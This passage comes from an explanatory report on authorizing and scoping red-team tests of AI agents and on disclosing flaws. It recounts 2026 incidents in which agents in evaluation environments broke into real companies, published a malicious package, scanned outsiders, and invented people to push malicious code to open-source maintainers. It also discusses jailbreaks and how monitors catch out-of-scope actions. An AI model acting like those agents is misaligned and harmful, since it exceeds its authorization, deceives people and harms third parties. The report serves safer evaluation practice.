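| An open-source project in a code repository | The project's maintainers for the project, and the repository's operator for the platform |
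| Another company's website or benchmark server | That company |
| A member of the public whom the agent might contact or deceive | That person |

OpenAI can license an evaluator to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol breaks into computers, but it could not have authorized anyone to break into Hugging Face. A developer also cannot consent on behalf of a stranger who receives a fraudulent email from an agent. An evaluator studying how well models deceive people should recruit participants who consent to the study.

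### Who is answerable when an agent exceeds its scope

Suppose an evaluator has valid permission to test an AI agent in a sandbox, and the agent breaks into a third party's server. Nobody authorized that access. The agent cannot be prosecuted, so any legal responsibility would have to rest with the people behind it.

Criminal liability mostly depends on what the people running the test intended or knew. The American offence requires intentional access, and the British ones require the person to know that the access or act is unauthorized. An evaluator whose agent unexpectedly exceeds its authorization has probably committed no crime in either country. But using an agent is not a complete defence, because under the British offence of impairing a computer, causing an act counts as doing it. An engineer who notices that the agent has broken into a system and leaves the agent running for another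 hour is in a much worse position than one who stops it immediately, because the first engineer knowingly lets the unauthorized access continue.

The law is less settled when an evaluator knew beforehand that an agent might take unsanctioned actions, because Congress and Parliament wrote these statutes in 1986 and 1990, long before software could choose its own targets. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* describes 19 such actions by agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, some of them against real people and organisations. Evaluators have therefore had good reason to expect this behaviour since July 2026. The British offences would probably still not apply, because knowing that an agent might do this is different from knowing that it is doing it. A court might take a harsher view of an evaluator that deliberately avoided finding out.

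The server's owner may have a better chance in a civil court, where carelessness can be enough. The owner would have to show that the evaluator had a duty to take care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused a loss. The owner could make a similar claim against the developer, which trained the model and may have helped to design the test. It is unclear how a court would divide the blame between the evaluator and the developer. According to Martin, the British government plans to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit", which suggests that ministers do not think the present rules are adequate.

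The contract can settle who pays, but not who is guilty of a crime. A reasonable starting point is that whoever ran the sandbox pays if it fails, and the developer pays if it knew about a dangerous tendency in the model and did not warn the evaluator. A small evaluator also needs an indemnity, a promise by the developer to cover claims from outsiders, because one large claim could bankrupt it. The developer may fairly object that an evaluator with nothing to lose will be careless, but excluding reckless conduct from the indemnity would address most of that concern.

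### Evaluators who test without an invitation

An uninvited evaluator has only a customer's permission. This is a small problem for open-weight models, because researchers can download the model and run it on their own computers, though they still have to follow the licence. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for example, ended a user's rights if the user relied on the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

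Closed models are more difficult to test because their terms of service usually forbid what safety testers need to try, such as jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions). Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined seven companies' policies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. From their own and their colleagues' experience, they knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had documented plagiarism in its images, and lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars. Testers may also face legal threats. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking.

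This evidence is informal, by the paper's own account. It comes from people who went ahead with safety research, so it leaves out those who were too worried to start. It shows that suspensions happen, but not how much research they prevent.

The paper proposes two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour for researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. The company would promise not to sue them, would treat their work as authorized under the CFAA, and would bring no claim under section 1201. It would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research, and would publicly confirm their good faith if someone else sued them.

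The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects the researcher's account, because a company that promises not to sue can still end a project by cutting off access. Under the proposal, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, and would not restrict research because the findings might hurt its interests. It would let researchers appeal suspensions and would restore wrongly closed accounts. Universities or nonprofits could also approve researchers on the company's behalf and take responsibility for any misuse of the access keys they gave out. Meta shared social media data in a similar way through the University of Michigan.

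In return, researchers would test only systems in scope, avoid harming users, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

The most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved that power in their existing safe harbours for security research. A researcher with findings that embarrass the company has little reason to trust a promise that the company can cancel by deciding the researcher acted in bad faith.

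Even a generous safe harbour covers only the developer's own claims. It does not bind prosecutors, so researchers who test whether a model will generate illegal images could still be prosecuted. A developer also cannot waive the rights of a cloud host or another customer, just as a client cannot authorize tests of anything it does not control.

OpenAI responded first. After seeing an early draft, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. Developers including Anthropic and OpenAI have since run bug bounties for jailbreaks, which give permission only to testers the company admits and only for the flaws it asks about. These bounties fall well short of the proposal, which was meant to protect researchers the company would not have chosen.

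Critics worry that safe harbours would shelter bad actors, who could claim to be researchers when caught. The British government has a similar concern about a broad research defence. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, and that anyone who broke the rules would lose it. Someone who stole data and demanded money, for example, would not be protected, because they would not have followed a disclosure policy. Experience abroad supports this reply. British industry groups told The Record that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws than Britain, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result.

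The reply is convincing for the legal safe harbour but weaker for the technical one. A court can judge a lawsuit months later, but a company has to decide at once whether to cut off an account that keeps asking how to make a pathogen. If it waits and the user turns out to be malicious, withdrawing the protection won't take back the answers. A university or nonprofit should therefore approve researchers before they start testing the most dangerous subjects. For other subjects, the company could keep its automatic suspensions as long as a person reviews appeals within a few days.

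Without a safe harbour, an uninvited evaluator should stay within its own account, avoid other people's data, and keep a record of what it did and why. It should also get legal advice before it tries to bypass anything that works as an access control.

### A checklist for a valid authorization

Before a test starts, the evaluator should be able to confirm each of the following:

1. For every target, the evaluator knows who controls it, and someone with the power to bind that organisation has signed.
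2. Where two organisations share control of a target, both have agreed in writing.
3. The evaluator has checked the testing rules of every cloud host and other supplier involved.
4. The document describes the most alarming parts of the test in plain words, such as "agents will try to steal passwords from this server", and the client's senior managers have read them.
5. The permission covers everyone and everything that will carry out the test, including subcontractors and AI agents.
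6. The client accepts that the work is authorized under the computer-misuse laws of each country involved, gives up any claim under section 1201, and waives any conflicting terms of service.
7. The permission has start and end dates, and both sides know who can suspend it.
8. At least two people at the client can confirm the permission at any hour, and a senior person at any body likely to respond to an alarm already knows about the test.
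9. The client has promised to confirm publicly that it authorized the work if the police or an outsider objects.
10. The two sides have agreed who pays for lawyers and for harm to outsiders, and the evaluator has checked whether the client is immune from lawsuits.
11. Both sides have agreed in writing that any system or person not on the list is off limits, even if an agent finds a way to reach it.

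## Writing the scope of a red-team test for AI agents

Security testers need to know where their permission ends, so they write down its limits in a scope document before they start. A typical scope document lists the targets, off-limits systems, dates and forbidden actions, such as crashing a server or deceiving staff. It also lists people on both sides who can be reached at night and specifies when testers must stop, for example if they come across customers' personal data.

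Every scope document has gaps, and human testers fill them with common sense. If the document doesn't mention the company next door, they don't break into it, because they know the client didn't intend it and they could go to prison. An AI agent may fill the same gap differently. In one of the 2026 incidents, an agent attacked a real company during an exercise. When Anthropic replayed the run and asked the model whether it had authorization, it answered yes in 75% of samples. When asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model answered every time that the authorization did not cover it.

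Agents also have many more chances to go wrong, because evaluators run thousands of simulations before a release and a single run can last more than a day. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. With so many runs, even a very rare failure will probably happen to some evaluator.

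An evaluator has to write the scope in the contract, for people, and in the prompt that gives the agent its starting instructions. The evaluator also has to build the limits into the network, so that they hold when the agent misreads or ignores the prompt.

### Real companies attacked from Irregular's test environment

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations from a test environment that Irregular had built (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

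The models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's prompt stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. In fact it was connected to the internet, and neither company knew. The incidents unfolded differently:

- **The shared name.** Irregular had invented a target company whose name also belonged to a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach its goal in the simulation, found the real company and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.
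- **The public package.** Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it, within about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- **The expired target.** An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into one company's systems. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

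Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates it to January and brings the total to four incidents in seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's testing software. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information. This section refers to the case as the broken exit. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

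Other developers had used the same environment. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that an OpenAI model had also broken into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Meta also had an incident involving Irregular.

The companies disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the models. Irregular thinks the shared-name incident reveals nothing notable about any model's behaviour. In July, Anthropic similarly called the incidents closer to an operational failure, but by September it had concluded that its models had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. Anthropic's later view is better supported, because it rests on weeks of experiments with the transcripts. However, an evaluator can't retrain the model, so it has to write a scope that works even if the model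 is reckless.

### The UK AI Security Institute's open network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month, although its network was working as intended. The 19 unsanctioned actions mentioned earlier took place between July 25 and 28, in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

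Most of the actions came from one agent that spent more than a day trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code and sent messages to the project's maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but the agent came close to causing it. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI.

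AISI had connected the agents to the internet so they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. According to OpenAI (2026), the scope in the prompt identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. But it did not explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet.

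AISI's sandbox kept the agents away from AISI's own computers, and no agent tried to break out. But the sandbox didn't protect anyone on the open internet. Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that and the missing filters.

The developers and the institute may also have had different tests in mind. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the parties had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how each side expected internet-enabled tests to run. A single scope document signed by everyone would probably have exposed that disagreement before the test began.

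### Why the agents went out of bounds

The most obvious mistake in the Irregular cases was the false statement about the internet. A model told that it has no internet access has a reason to treat every system it finds as part of the test. But a true statement would not have been enough, since AISI's agents had internet access that nobody had hidden from them. Both prompts lacked an order to leave outsiders alone. If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, "you have no internet access" becomes false and misleading, while "do not access the internet" still works.

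Anthropic tested how much such orders help by replaying parts of the incidents with small changes. In the shared-name case, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a registration record showing that the company was long established made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining activity was harmless reading. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. The model had already identified the company as real, so only information about permission changed its behavior.

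Instructions also become less effective as a run continues. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the scope came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. These replays began when the model was already doing something harmful, so a boundary set at the start might work better. Still, it would be unwise to rely on one sentence at the start of a 30-hour run.

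Impossible tasks contributed to agents' misbehavior in several cases, as METR had found in the Hugging Face investigation. In the expired-target and broken-exit runs, the targets had disappeared. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent within the rules. AISI cautions that this is only part of the explanation, because agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed.

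Giving the model an approved way to quit seems to help a lot. Anthropic replayed the expired-target run with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task, without penalty, by giving a valid reason. The model then quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. The broken exit shows why someone should test the exit command before the run.

Shared names are easier to prevent. Irregular checks its fictional names against real companies and websites, but the check missed the real domain, which was obscure. A name that is unused when the evaluator designs a test may also belong to someone a year later. Internet standards reserve the endings ".test" and ".example", so nobody can register addresses under them. Using one would ensure that the test address doesn't match a real one, but an agent could still search for the company's name, and the ending might reveal the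 test to a perceptive model. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the name check before every batch of runs.

Finally, nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI's alert came from its general security monitoring on the fourth day, and the runs in Irregular's environment went unnoticed for months. Irregular explains that the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, so ordinary monitoring tools also flag attacks that are part of the test. Anthropic's standard misuse filters, for example, flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three transcripts it tested, including many from before the model reached the internet.

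A monitor for a hacking test must therefore be given the scope. The simplest monitor checks every network connection against the list of targets, regardless of how aggressively the agent attacks those targets. A second monitor can use an AI model to review the agent's actions. NIST, the American standards agency, found that AI reviewers work best with concrete examples of what to look for and what to ignore. They should also judge the actions without seeing the agent's explanation. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

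### When the people affected found out

| | Irregular's environment (Anthropic's runs) | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached outsiders | January 2026, then from April | July 25 to 28 |
| Tests stopped | July 23 | July 28 |
| Incidents discovered | July 24; the fourth in August | July 28 |
| Outsiders notified | July 27; the fourth by September 9 | Before the report of August 4 |
| Account published | July 30 and September 9 | August 4 |

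Both organisations published quickly and openly. AISI also contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. Later that day it disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons.

Anthropic could have warned the affected organisations sooner. It identified the first three incidents on a Friday and contacted the organisations the following Monday. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published. Three days is a long time for a company to be unaware that someone has its passwords. An evaluator should warn each victim within 24 hours of identifying it, even if the investigation has barely begun, and correct the details later.

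The warning should cover when the agent got in, what it took or changed, and what it left behind. It should also list the passwords to replace and name someone who can answer questions. It does not have to name the model or the developer, so it need not reveal much confidential information. The contract should let the evaluator send the warning without the developer's approval, because a developer worried about its reputation might want to delay it.

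If the agent acted through a platform, the evaluator should also tell the platform's operator. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts open-source projects, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users the agent had interacted with. Anthropic told the PyPI team about the malicious package. The evaluator should also tell each person an agent tried to deceive that the colleague or reviewer who wrote to them did not exist. A national cybersecurity agency can help when a victim does not reply, since many people ignore an unexpected email from a stranger about a break-in.

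The evaluator also holds stolen data, because its transcripts contain whatever the agent copied. It should lock those transcripts and ask the victim before deleting them, since they may be the only evidence of what happened. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects legal questions after such incidents to depend partly on how organisations establish authority, accountability and evidence.

### New rules for outside testers

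Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It resumed them with new conditions, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out. The company asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to these practices:

1. **No internet by default.** The test environment connects only to the model itself. The evaluator keeps its access keys outside the environment and verifies the setup before every evaluation.
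2. **A trial of the sandbox.** The model under test first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox, without internet access and under close human supervision. Its instructions are to stop and report if it finds a way out.
3. **Solvable tasks.** The evaluator confirms that each challenge has a solution.
4. **Boundaries written as instructions.** Every prompt states the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network, as orders rather than descriptions.
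5. **Live monitoring.** A monitor that has the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of bounds, the monitor alerts a person and ends it.

An evaluator that needs internet access has to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally.

AISI is making similar changes. It is adding the fine-grained network controls used in all its other evaluations to its cybersecurity tests, and staff now have to justify internet access instead of getting it by default. It is also introducing live monitoring that can block actions, checking that the intended solution works, and auditing past tests. By October, open internet access was no longer standard in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*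 (2026). Irregular has promised to agree on each challenge's setup with its customers and to recheck names before each run. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

Anthropic's list would have prevented most of what went wrong, but it omits shared names, a working way to abandon a task, and notice to outsiders. An evaluator should add all three.

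The rules also give the developer a say in how the evaluator designs its tests. That is reasonable when the test involves the developer's own dangerous model, but a developer could use its say over internet access to block a test likely to embarrass it. The two sides should agree in advance on what counts as reliable detection, so that the developer needs a technical reason to refuse.

### What tight limits cost

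Real attackers use the internet to download tools, read documentation and look up their victims. AISI and Irregular both argue that a test without internet access can be unrealistic, and Irregular warns that an unrealistic test is less useful for reducing the risk of misuse after release. If such a test makes a dangerous model look safe, the developer may release it with weak safeguards. This is a serious objection to sealing the network, though neither organisation gives a figure for how much that lowers a model's score.

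Evaluators can recover part of the loss. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, and evaluators can supply those from a local copy of common software libraries and manuals. Evaluators can also simulate public services, including any that the intended solution relies on. Anthropic is unsure whether the designers of the public-package challenge intended players to publish a package, but if they did, the task needed a fake registry. Evaluators should write out the whole solution before the test and check that every step stays inside the range.

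Some abilities, such as finding an unexpected route through a supplier, will still be hard to measure this way. To test those, the evaluator could allow connections to a few named sites while a person watches.

An open network can also make results less reliable. One of AISI's agents left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. AISI therefore could not treat each of those runs as an independent measure of what a model can do alone. In the shared-name case, the real website lacked several common protections, and Irregular thinks most leading models could have broken into it, so breaking into a site like that shows very little skill.

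If the prompt forbids contact with outsiders, the evaluator will not learn whether the model would have left them alone without being told to. AISI had given Mythos 5 no such order, so it learned that the model would try to deceive outsiders. AISI says it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour, but the people the agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

Researchers can study the same tendency in a simulation. Anthropic built one with a task that the model could solve only by going out of scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, so these rates don't measure how often the models would harm people they believed to be real. Evaluators should accept that uncertainty, because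 removing it would mean giving the models a chance to harm real people.

If a model does not complete a task under the limits the evaluator set, the evaluator should report only that result and should not claim that the model cannot carry out the attack.

### A worked scope for an invented test

Suppose a developer asks a small evaluator to test whether an unreleased model, with its misuse filters off, can steal a file from a medium-sized company. The evaluator builds a twelve-machine network to simulate the company and plans 200 runs. After checking who can authorize the test, both sides sign the scope below. The last column shows which of the 2026 failures each item would probably have prevented or cut short.

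| Item | What the scope states | 2026 failures it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | The twelve machines, listed by address. Everything else is off limits, including any system with the same or a similar name. Staff search for the company's name before each day's runs. | Shared name |
| Permitted actions | Scanning, breaking into and copying files from the twelve machines. | None by itself |
| Forbidden actions | Connecting to any other system, creating accounts, publishing anything, contacting anyone, and leaving messages for other runs. | All five, if the agent obeys |
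| Solvable task | A staff member has completed the task using only permitted actions. Software checks every ten minutes that the targets are working. | Expired target, broken exit, some AISI runs |
| Way out | A tested command lets the agent end the task without penalty. | Expired target, broken exit |
| Network rule | No internet. The only outside connection goes to the model. Tools come from a local library. Someone who did not build the network tests the block before each batch. | All five |
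| Monitor | One program compares every connection with the target list. Another reviews the agent's actions without its reasoning. A person is on duty throughout. | All five |
| Stop conditions | Any attempt to connect elsewhere ends the run. Contact with a real outsider, or a failed monitor, ends all runs until both sides agree to restart. | All five |
| Dates | January 11 to 15, 2027, from 9:00 to 17:00. No run lasts longer than eight hours, and the targets stay up for the whole day. | Expired target |
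| Contacts | Two people on each side and one at the company that hosts the servers, all reachable at any hour. | None, but they speed up the response |
| Notice to outsiders | The evaluator warns anyone affected within 24 hours of identifying them, along with any platform involved. The developer cannot delay this. | None, but Anthropic's first notices would have gone out sooner |

The eight-hour limit may be too short for a difficult attack, since the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. An evaluator that wants longer runs should arrange night shifts for the person on duty, because the worst behaviour tended to come late in those runs.

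The agent needs its own version of the scope, short enough to repeat:

> Attack only the twelve machines listed below. Do not connect to, scan or log in to any other system, even if you can reach it or its name matches the target's. Do not create accounts, publish anything or contact anyone. If you are unsure whether something is in scope, leave it alone. If the targets stop responding or the task looks impossible, use the end-task command and explain why. You will not be penalised for ending the task.

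Because reminders lose their effect so quickly, the evaluator's software should add the second sentence to every result it returns to the agent. This makes the exercise only slightly less realistic and uses few extra tokens.

Evaluators often have little time for paperwork. Irregular, for example, typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests. An evaluator that can't include every item in the scope should keep the network rule and the test of it, because they would have prevented all five failures whatever the models believed or intended. The monitor is the next priority because a block can fail, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator that has not verified the block by the start date should postpone the test, or decline the work if the developer will not wait.

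## Reporting a flaw to the developer first, and how long to wait

When an agent breaks into a stranger's server, the evaluator should warn the victim within a day. A flaw in the developer's own model or safeguards is usually less urgent, so the evaluator can let the developer fix it before telling anyone else. Computer-security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, and most of their routine suits AI evaluators. The exception is often the last step, publishing the details, because a working way past a model's safeguards could enable harm and rarely helps anyone protect themselves.

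### The five steps and the usual deadlines

1. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor, the company that makes the product. The report explains how to reproduce the flaw and when the finder intends to publish.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report, and its engineers check that the flaw is real.
3. The vendor prepares a fix, and ideally the finder tests it.
4. As the deadline approaches, a vendor that needs more time asks for it and explains why.
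5. The finder publishes, either after the fix or when the deadline expires.

A finder who can't reach a vendor, or needs to reach several, can ask the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University for help. CERT/CC has handled flaw reports since 1988. According to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, staff try to verify a report before deciding whether to take it on. If they do, they contact the vendor themselves.

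CERT/CC (2000) announced that from October 9 of that year it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has that rule. CERT/CC may publish earlier if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing an established standard, and it will negotiate dates. It counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact the vendor, so a vendor gains no time by ignoring its emails.

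Google Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users can install it. A vendor that has nearly finished can ask for 14 extra days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90. The team states the deadline in its initial report to the vendor (Google Project Zero, 2019).

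Project Zero used to say nothing in public about a flaw until it published the details. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team publishes the vendor, product, report date and deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Companies that build on the product then know that a fix may be coming. The trial was still running on November 3, 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed several flaws that the team had reported to Apple on October 30, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

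Other organisations allow less time. Anthropic aims to share details of flaws it finds in other companies' software after 30 days if they are serious and 45 days if they are not. RCE Security's *Disclosure Policy* gives vendors up to 45 days if they cooperate but only 14 if they don't reply, because the firm has found that vendors who stay silent for two weeks almost never answer.

### What happened when vendors tried to keep flaws secret

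In July 2005, Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS), planned to speak at the Black Hat conference about Cisco's routers, which direct much of the internet's traffic. Lynn had found that an attacker could take control of a router through a type of flaw that many experts expected only to crash it. Cisco had quietly fixed the flaw in April. ISS and Cisco withdrew the talk, and workers tore Lynn's slides out of the printed conference materials. Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway. The companies went to court the same day, and Lynn settled the next day by accepting a permanent order not to discuss the material.

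The order came too late to keep the flaw secret, because copies of the slides were already spreading online. Cisco published an advisory about the flaw two days after the talk. Until then, its customers had little reason to install an update quickly, since nobody had told them how important it was.

Three years later, Boston's transit authority, the MBTA, won a court order blocking a talk but failed to keep the information secret. Three MIT students planned to tell the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2008 how they had defeated the MBTA's fare cards. They met MBTA officials less than a week beforehand. The MBTA sued, and a federal judge barred the students from speaking for ten days, which covered the conference. But attendees already had the slides on a disc, and the MBTA had attached the students' confidential report to its public court filings. A second judge refused to extend the order,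 doubting that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applied to giving a talk.

The MBTA had a reasonable complaint, because it could not repair a fare system in a week. The students said they had always meant to leave out the details that would let people ride free. If they had reported the flaw months earlier and named a publication date, the MBTA would have had time to act and a much weaker case for going to court.

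Dan Kaminsky handled a far more serious flaw in the same year, this one in the Domain Name System, which turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could exploit the flaw to send people to a fake version of their bank's website. It affected software from many suppliers, so a fix from one would have alerted attackers to the weakness in the others. Engineers from the main suppliers met privately at Microsoft in March 2008 and released their patches together on July 8. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the flaw until a talk on August 6, to give network operators about a month to install the patches.

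The details came out after 13 days. On July 21, another researcher published a good guess, and a security firm that already knew the answer accidentally posted an explanation. Attack code followed within days. A small group had kept the secret for months, but it did not last once thousands of experts knew there was something to find. Operators who had already installed the patches were much safer than they would have been if the leak had come first. The patches did not remove the underlying weakness, but they made the attack much harder and were well worth releasing.

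These cases suggest that a court order is a poor way to keep a technical secret, and that even a secret kept voluntarily will probably leak before the planned date. An evaluator should therefore tell as few people as possible until a fix is ready, and decide in advance what to do if the details get out. It should also make sure the developer eventually tells its customers about the flaw.

### Evidence that disclosure speeds up repairs

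Supporters of deadlines argue that vendors fix flaws faster when they know the public will find out. In the best-known test of this idea, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published software flaws, to compare how quickly vendors patched public flaws with how quickly they patched those that were still private.

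An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch. When a flaw was published immediately, the patch came almost 29 days sooner. Vendors patched severe flaws faster and responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The slower response may mean that a coordinator helps, but CERT/CC chooses which reports to accept and may pick those that vendors would have taken seriously anyway.

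The study's main weakness is that it did not randomly assign flaws to be public or private. The Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyses data from 2001 to 2003 that the researchers had shared, and finds that public flaws stayed unpatched for longer. The post suggests that finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that vendors took 35% longer to patch privately reported flaws, or 63% longer in a revised model.

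That conclusion is doubtful. The post reports that its model fits the data very poorly. It also seems to have the result backwards, because in this kind of model a positive number for private reports normally means vendors patched those flaws sooner. The reanalysis shows how much the answer depends on the adjustments, but it doesn't confirm the original finding.

Arora and colleagues' result is still the best evidence that publicity puts useful pressure on vendors. But the data are more than 20 years old, and the study measured how fast vendors released patches, not how much harm users suffered. Getting a patch 29 days sooner may not be worth it if attackers knew about the flaw the whole time. A deadline is meant to create some of the same pressure without exposing users in this way. The study is consistent with that idea but did not directly test it.

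### What carries over to AI

The usual rules for reporting software bugs work well for AI flaws that are ordinary bugs, such as a fault that exposes one customer's conversations to another. Jailbreaks differ from such bugs in several ways.

A developer can sometimes respond to a jailbreak faster than a software vendor can patch a program. Most leading models run on the developer's servers, so a new filter protects every conversation as soon as the developer turns it on. Users have nothing to install, which removes the main reason for Project Zero's extra 30 days.

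The quickest well-documented repair took 18 days, well within CERT/CC's 45, but the developer was under unusual pressure because its best model was offline. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a way to get it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. By June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter was blocking the technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked more harmless coding requests.

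The dispute over Fable 5 also shows why the developer needs a detailed written report. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not explain the concern. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, noted that Anthropic described the evidence as only verbal, while the administration cited a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. An evaluator should run that comparison before reporting a jailbreak, because a bypass matters much less if it provides only what other models already do.

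Anthropic has since drafted a 0-to-4 severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A shared scale would help evaluators and developers agree on deadlines. But a jailbreak scores lower on ease of finding if a trusted finder keeps it confidential, so the finder's discretion could make the flaw look less urgent. An evaluator should therefore ask the developer to set the repair date on the assumption that the method could leak at any time.

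A jailbreak may also have no complete fix. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and CNAS reported that the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An evaluator should therefore count a flaw as fixed when the reported method and its obvious variants stop working, as with Kaminsky's patches. If the developer can't achieve even that by the deadline, the evaluator should still announce that the weakness exists but keep the method private.

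The same jailbreak often works on models from several developers. This resembles Kaminsky's problem, but developers don't need to release their fixes on the same day. A software patch can reveal the flaw to anyone who compares the old program with the new one, while outsiders can't inspect a filter on a developer's servers, so each developer should fix its model as soon as it can. For open-weight models, nobody can add a filter to copies already downloaded, so secrecy about the method may be the only protection left.

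A dangerous capability differs from a software bug because there is no faulty part to replace. Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model can plan an attack on a power grid. The model is working as its training made it work, but the developer can add safeguards, limit who gets access or postpone the release. The evaluator should tell the developer at once and ask for an answer before the release date, because a 45-day wait is useless if the model comes out in two weeks. People outside the developer, such as the engineers who protect the grid, may be best able to reduce the danger.

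### The 2025 proposal and the channels built since

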